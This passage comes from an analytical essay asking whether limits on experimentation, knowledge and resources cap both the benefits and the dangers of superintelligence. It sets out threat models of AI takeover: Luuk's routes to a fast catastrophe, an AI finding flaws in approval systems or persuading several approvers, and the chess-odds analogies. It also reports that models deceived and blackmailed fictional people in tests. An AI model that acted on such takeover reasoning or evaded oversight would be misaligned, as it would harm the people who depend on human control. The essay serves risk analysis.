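A superintelligence could also improve the science of wellbeing, starting with larger experiments. *What makes us happy?*, in The Jerusalem Post, describes a study whose organisers hope to recruit at least 30,000 volunteers to try short activities meant to increase happiness. If they divided 30,000 people into ten equal groups, they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations between any two groups. An AI that talked to a billion willing people could test thousands of activities at once and learn which kinds of people benefit from each.

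Large experiments would help identify causes and reduce random error, but long-term effects would still take time to appear, as they do in drug trials. Van der Maden and colleagues observe that wellbeing changes slowly, while AI systems go through rapid cycles of optimisation. An AI that had to optimise quickly would therefore have an incentive to use whichever proxy measure responded fastest, such as the number of clicks a design gets in a day.

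Even with better instruments, an AI looking for a pattern of brain activity that goes with happiness would have to compare brain scans with something, most likely people's own reports. Kaiser and Oswald make this point about existing brain research, which has to assume that the reports mean something before it can link them to the brain. A scanner might reduce random error in the reports, but it would not remove any systematic error they all shared. If one person's 6 feels the same as another's 8, it is not clear what observation could prove it.

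Experiments can help least with defining wellbeing. They could show that people who achieve their ambitions are less happy than they expected, which might lead the composer to reconsider, but not that she would be wrong to prefer her symphony to happiness.

### Serving people's own choices

An AI might avoid the problem by helping people get what they choose. It would not need to know whether the composer's symphony is good for her, only that she wants to write it. This policy is attractive, especially for an AI unsure of its theory of wellbeing, but choices are also a proxy for wellbeing. The students who use social media because their friends do may each be making the best choice open to them, even though they would all prefer that nobody used it. An AI that gave each of them a better feed would serve their choices but ignore that preference.

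In *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding raises two deeper objections. The first is that people's values conflict too sharply for any single goal to represent them. Some people think the ideal future population is zero, because nobody would then suffer, while others want it to be as large as possible. A vote or a compromise can settle what an AI does, but cannot give both groups what they want.

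Vinding's other objection applies even to an AI that serves one person. A brain cannot contain enough information to specify what its owner would want in every possible future, so present preferences leave most future choices open. Vinding compares the task to working out what someone will want for dinner in twenty years, from ingredients that nobody has invented yet. A little new information can also reverse a person's values. Vinding used to think that happiness and suffering both count, but came to prioritise reducing suffering after reading a modest number of new arguments.

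The point about information is weaker than it looks, because a short rule can cover countless cases. Someone can oppose torture without having considered every possible victim. Rules are harder to apply when they conflict, or when a situation is so new that nobody knows which rule fits, but an AI can then explain the situation and ask people rather than predict their answers. If those answers depend on which arguments people hear, an AI that selects the arguments also influences the answers. It could reduce this influence, but not eliminate it, by letting people hear rival advisers and take their time.

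Cosmos Institute uses an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper against attempts to work out the best future in advance. If human knowledge grows, Popper wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". People find out what is worth wanting partly by living in different ways, so a theorist who ranks futures today must do so without much of the knowledge they will gain.

A superintelligence could escape part of this argument, because it could foresee discoveries that were new only to people, much as a teacher can often anticipate what a pupil will learn next week. It could not foresee its own discoveries in full, since that would mean having already made them. Nor could it know for certain how people would judge a way of life that nobody had tried. Popper's point gives an AI a reason to prefer plans that people can revise as they learn. It does not make all futures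 impossible to compare, and the institute itself accepts that some are much better than others.

Some plans cannot be revised, such as creating new kinds of mind to settle other solar systems. An AI cannot ask these minds beforehand whether they want to exist or what they would count as a good life, and the way it designs them will determine much of what they say when it asks them later.

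## Whether the limits reduce the danger

The limits that would hinder a helpful AI may also seem to protect people from a dangerous one. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, reached this conclusion in 2023. Lee accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at almost every intellectual task, but he does not accept that one AI will master so many tasks so quickly that it can take over the world. He argues that inventing a decisive technology would take years of trial and error, and a lot of help from people who would want to know what they were building and why. Much of the knowledge an AI would need is private. For instance, armed forces and arms companies know a great deal about making weapons and are unlikely to share that knowledge with a rogue AI.

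Arguments like this usually leave several premises unstated. In full, the reassuring argument runs as follows:

1. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would need new knowledge about the physical world.
2. It would have to gain this knowledge quickly, before people could respond.
3. It would have to predict precisely what people would do.
4. It would need large resources from the start.
5. Limits on experiments, prediction and resources put at least one of these out of reach.
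6. Therefore no AI could cause a catastrophe, however intelligent.

If the AI must meet all four requirements, the conclusion follows, because failing to meet any one of them would stop it. But a limit offers no protection if it blocks something the AI doesn't need.

### When slow experiments prevent a catastrophe

Luuk, whose model of discovery capped the advantage of a more intelligent researcher, also examined when the first two premises hold. Luuk calls a catastrophe fast if it takes between a few minutes and a couple of weeks, and slow if it takes months or years. Six conditions lead to a fast one:

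1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. The AI either has the knowledge it needs already or lacks it.
3. If it lacks the knowledge, it gains it quickly.
4. It quickly turns the knowledge into control, which for Luuk means the set of actions that an agent has the access and permission to carry out.
5. The knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
6. It quickly uses this ability to do so.

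The second condition only determines whether the third applies. If an AI already has the knowledge, the third condition does not apply, so the length of experiments makes no difference. Luuk therefore distinguishes three routes to a fast catastrophe.

| Route | What the AI has to learn first | Effect of slow experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Existing means, where only restrictions on access prevent a catastrophe | Little or nothing | None |
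| Purely digital means | Perhaps a lot, but tests can run at the speed of computers | Small |
| New physical technology | The results of experiments that nobody has run | Large, because the knowledge takes months or years to arrive |

The experimental limit therefore blocks only the route through new physical technology. How much this reduces the danger depends on how likely each route is to lead to a catastrophe, which Luuk does not estimate. If each of the three routes had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. Closing the physical route would lower it to about 10 per cent.

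Even the physical route may be quicker than Lee expects. When Lee raised the problem with Bostrom, he answered that a superintelligence could choose designs that work despite uncertainty about the details. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar answer. Choosing such designs helps only if the designer knows roughly how large the errors could be. Lee also replies that the idea is a small part of any invention, and that people would still have to do most of the work of building it.

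Luuk's conditions are sufficient for a fast catastrophe, but a catastrophe could also happen without them, either by accident or slowly. An AI that needed three years of experiments could behave well while it ran them and then use the results to cause harm.

Luuk concludes that safety depends mainly on restricting what AI systems can do and what they can find out, and less on restricting their intelligence. A formula for an agent's effect on the world expresses the idea:

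effect = IKC + KC + C,

where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, each scored from 0 to 1. If K is 0.5 and C is 0.1, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases the effect only from 0.15 to 0.20. Raising control to 1, with intelligence still at 0, increases it from 0.15 to 1.5. Luuk offers the formula as a way of organising the argument, not as a measured law, and it assumes from the outset that control matters most. Luuk's support for that assumption is historical. Rulers of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state have done enormous harm with little understanding of economics or public health.

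Luuk's simulations suggest that mandatory approvals slow a superintelligent agent proportionally more than an ordinary one. When Luuk made 10 of the 100 hypotheses in the digital setting wait for authorisation, the superintelligent agent's advantage fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. The ordinary agent already spent most of its time on useless tests, so the delays added proportionally less to its total time. The simulated agents could not avoid the approvals, but a real AI might find a flaw in the system that enforces them.

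Some people hold that every sufficiently complex system has such a flaw and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk accepts that, if they are right, restrictions on control would be futile and the only hope would be that the AI did not want to cause harm. But Luuk denies that this follows from superintelligence alone. The AI would need to find the flaw, have the access to use it, and act before anyone responded. Each of these depends on how people have built the particular system.

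### People as obstacles and as suppliers

The third premise, about predicting people precisely, is weak because AI systems already shift average opinion without detailed knowledge of their listeners and can adjust as they go. Precise prediction would matter most if an AI needed a particular person to do a particular thing.

Organisations can require several people to approve an important action separately, so that persuading one of them is not enough. If an AI had a 0.3 probability of persuading each of three people, its probability of persuading all three would be 0.3³, or about 0.03, assuming their judgements are independent. The protection is weaker if an argument that convinces one of them would probably convince the others.

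Lee's point about private knowledge gives some support to the fourth premise, about resources, and so does the distinction that computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw between capability and power. In the passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they use it to argue against the idea that superintelligence would make human labour unnecessary. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more and more jobs to consist of working with AI and controlling it.

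This may well happen, but it depends on what people choose to do. Luuk points out that companies have commercial reasons to give AI systems wide access and to remove approval steps that slow them down. An AI that began with few resources could therefore end up with many because people gave them to it. If a government or a company used an AI to seize power, the AI would not need its own resources, since its user would supply them.

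### Being better than the opponent

An AI in a contest only has to do better than its opponent to win, even if both fall far short of the best possible performance. Searching for a cure is different, because the disease may be too difficult for every team, including one far ahead of its rivals.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI might gain a decisive advantage by being much better than people in only one or two respects. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who defeated much larger societies without having better brains. The example shows that the side with far fewer people can win, but it doesn't isolate the effect of superior skill or technology, since the Spanish also had many local allies and brought diseases that killed a large part of the population.

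Small advantages can also add up. A player who has a 55 per cent chance of winning each round of a game has about an 82 per cent chance of winning most of 100 independent rounds, and a 99.9 per cent chance of winning most of 1,000. The advantage matters much less when the outcome depends on one or two rounds, and no player has an advantage in a fair lottery. Greater ability therefore helps only where it can improve the odds, but a small improvement may be enough if the contest is long.

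### Chess with missing pieces

A dangerous AI might start with much greater skill than people but far fewer resources. Chess can be used to measure how far skill makes up for missing resources, because the stronger player can start without some of the pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an online essay, used this kind of handicap to argue that superintelligence is not omnipotence. It rated the program AlphaZero at about 3500 and estimated that playing without a queen would reduce its strength to about 1500. A grandmaster rated 2500 should then beat it easily.

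Programmers have since tested similar handicaps with special versions of Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess program. The project's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reported that no grandmaster had ever lost an official match to a program that started without a knight, at 15 minutes a player plus ten seconds a move. The following year Leela played faster games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest grandmasters. An online thread, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), dates the match in which Leela started without a knight to May 2025, and Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the results of that match and of a later one without a rook. The table adds results from the project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). In the blitz games, each player had about three minutes plus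 one or two seconds a move.

| Leela's handicap | Speed | Opponents | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | Blitz | Nakamura | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | Strong club players and masters, average rating 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
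| A queen, in return for the opponent's knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | Lost 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to win the prize that Leela's operator offered for beating it at the last of these handicaps. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the same speed, and nobody else who tried it finished with an even score. Opponents needed more than 70 moves on average to win. Leela often kept the position closed, so the players could not use their extra material without giving some of it back.

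The games in Jerusalem show how well the side with more resources had to play to win. The website that hosted them rates each player's accuracy by comparing their moves with a strong program's analysis. Nobody who started a rook ahead won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Leela kept the game complicated until the opponent overlooked something, and it did not need to predict any individual's moves to do this.

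Thinking time made a large difference. Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz but only 2321 in the slow games, where its opponents had more time and it still moved at blitz speed. The top grandmasters scored about 25 per cent against it in blitz. By the Elo formula, they would score about 90 per cent in slow games, or 85 per cent if Leela played as well as it did against the titled players in Jerusalem. This projection is rough because Leela's opponents in the slow games were weaker than the top grandmasters.

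The results partly confirm the essay's forecast about the missing queen. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, a person must be rated about 2400, close to international master strength, to break even in blitz when Leela starts without a queen. That is about 900 points above the forecast, and a grandmaster rated 2500 would have only a modest advantage. But if slow play lowers Leela's rating as much without a queen as it does without a rook, Leela would play at about 1800 in slow games, and the grandmaster would win nearly all of them. So there is a handicap that skill cannot overcome, but its size depends heavily on how much time the opponent has to think.

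Chess differs from the wider world in ways that could favour either people or an AI. Its rules are fixed and both players see the whole board, so programmers can train a program on an unlimited supply of simulated games. Leela's developers trained some of its networks specifically to play without certain pieces. An AI could not practise taking over the world like this. But hidden information alone would not necessarily protect people. A reader of Lee's essay points out that the AI AlphaStar plays the war game StarCraft better than almost all humans, even though each player has to guess what the other is doing. However, AlphaStar also learned in a game with fixed rules.

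Other differences favour the AI. A chess program cannot gain extra pieces except by promoting pawns, while an AI in the world could acquire money, computers and allies. Chess players also know from the first move that they have an opponent, while people might not know that an AI was working against them. The chess results show that the side with more resources does not always win, but they cannot be converted into odds for a real conflict, because nobody knows how many missing pieces would correspond to starting without an army or a power station.

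### Harm usually takes less knowledge

A person who knows nothing about watchmaking can stop a mechanical watch by removing any one of its essential parts. Bodies, power grids and institutions are similar, in that far more changes would damage them than improve them. Damaging them therefore takes much less knowledge than improving them, which requires finding a change that helps and then checking for side effects. In medicine, that checking can take years.

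The difference is even greater for wellbeing, because an AI that is indifferent to people has no need to define or measure it. If it wanted land for its factories, it would have no reason to work out what the composer should do about her symphony.

Some limits on speed also apply only to an AI that cares about people. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, an online discussion from 2026, quotes an interview in which Amodei says that an AI that did not have to care about people might go to Mars and build its own society with automated factories. When an AI has to improve human society humanely, there is "a maximum rate at which that can happen". Experiments would take just as long on Mars, but the AI would not have to wait for laws to change or for people to agree.

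However, large-scale, lasting harm can be difficult to cause because societies repair damage and keep spare capacity. Destroying one power station is much easier than permanently destroying a continent's electricity supply. An AI that wanted to survive without people would also have to keep power stations and chip factories running, which requires practical knowledge and industry that take a long time to build up. This gives such an AI a reason to wait, but it would not restrain a person who used AI to cause destruction and had no plan for afterwards.

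Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), takes this kind of misuse very seriously. He observes that people with the skill to cause mass deaths have usually had careers and a lot to lose, while most of those with the motive have lacked the skill. An AI adviser could give the skill to anyone, including people without these restraints. This danger would exist even if AI could hardly surpass the best human experts, because it would only need abilities they already have. Amodei also thinks that defence is especially hard in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. He is more hopeful that defenders can keep up with cyberattacks.

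Amodei also warns in the essay about AI systems that act on their own, though he accepts that the response time of the physical world may limit them. He compares them to a country of 50 million geniuses, which he thinks would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He answers the objection that it would have no bodies by saying that it could use existing robots and build more, and that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. He doesn't estimate how long any of this would take, so readers can't use the essay to check how likely a takeover would be.

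Whether an AI would choose to do this corresponds to Luuk's sixth condition, and the limits don't affect it. Amodei rejects the view that training inevitably produces AI systems that seek power. But he considers the risk real, because AI companies cannot yet train their systems reliably and models have deceived and blackmailed fictional people in tests. He still thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts "decisively and carefully".

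### More time and more mistakes

The limits could reduce the danger in several ways. One is that a plan with many steps that nobody can test beforehand will often fail, even if each step is likely to work. If a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that the whole plan works is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Lee makes a similar point about war, where commanders find out only in battle which of their assumptions were wrong.

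An AI could improve its chances by correcting its mistakes. If it could try each step twice, the probability that the plan worked would rise to 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. But a second attempt takes time, and people may notice the first one. An AI that had to avoid notice would therefore have fewer chances to learn from failure.

Unpredictable people would make long plans harder still. The effects of AI persuasion have mostly faded within months, so an AI that relied on someone's support for years would have to keep persuading them. Each attempt would give that person, and anyone they talked to, another chance to become suspicious.

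Slower progress would also give people time to respond. If a dangerous technology took three years to develop instead of three weeks, governments and companies might detect the work, restrict the AI's access or prepare defences. The chess results suggest that extra thinking time can help the weaker player a great deal, but in Jerusalem only the human players used it. In a slow struggle with an AI, both sides could use the extra time, and people would benefit only if they recognised the danger and agreed on what to do.

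Lee expects competition to provide further protection. He thinks that because knowledge is scattered among many organisations, there will be many AI systems with different strengths, none of which can take over. Amodei doubts such a balance would be reliable. Companies train their systems in similar ways, and many systems may derive from a few underlying models, so the AIs that are supposed to restrain a dangerous one could share its faults.

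### The same limits on the benefits

Anyone reassured by the limits should also apply them to the benefits expected of superintelligence. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (De Villiers-Botha, 2025), a draft book chapter, applies them to the argument that AI development should be sped up despite its energy use because superintelligence will later solve climate change.

1. An AI with the greatest possible intelligence would need vast amounts of computing power and time, so its answers might come too late to help.
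2. An AI that is useful sooner would have to be more limited, and might lack an ability that the problem requires.
3. Problems such as climate change and poverty persist partly because many people and organisations act in their own short-term interest.
4. A solution would have to persuade them to act differently, be morally acceptable, and work with limited time and resources.
5. Such a solution may not exist, and there is no good reason to be confident that an AI would find one in time.
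6. Therefore the hope of a solution does not justify large, known risks now.

The premise about computing time is the least convincing, because an AI does not have to consider every possibility to find a good answer. De Villiers-Botha also doubts that AI is close to human ability in general, but the progress of 2026 has weakened this doubt considerably. The point about cooperation does not depend on that doubt, since even an AI that knew exactly which policies would stop climate change might be unable to get two hundred governments to adopt them. It could avoid some of this difficulty by inventing cheap technology that people would want to use anyway, as de Villiers-Botha accepts.

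The chapter holds that a more limited AI could still be dangerous. Even people of ordinary intelligence threaten one another, and societies use rewards and punishments to restrain them. De Villiers-Botha argues that an AI able to solve problems beyond human ability would need the freedom to set its own goals, and might choose goals that are bad for people. Many of the promised benefits require large numbers of people to cooperate, but harm often does not, so the need for cooperation reduces the benefits more than the danger.

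If the limits reduce the benefits of superintelligence, they also reduce the risk it is reasonable to accept. Suppose someone would accept a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in return for everything that enthusiasts promise. If the limits halve the expected benefits, that person should accept a chance of only about 1 per cent. The case for going ahead would be as strong as it had seemed only if the limits also halved the danger.
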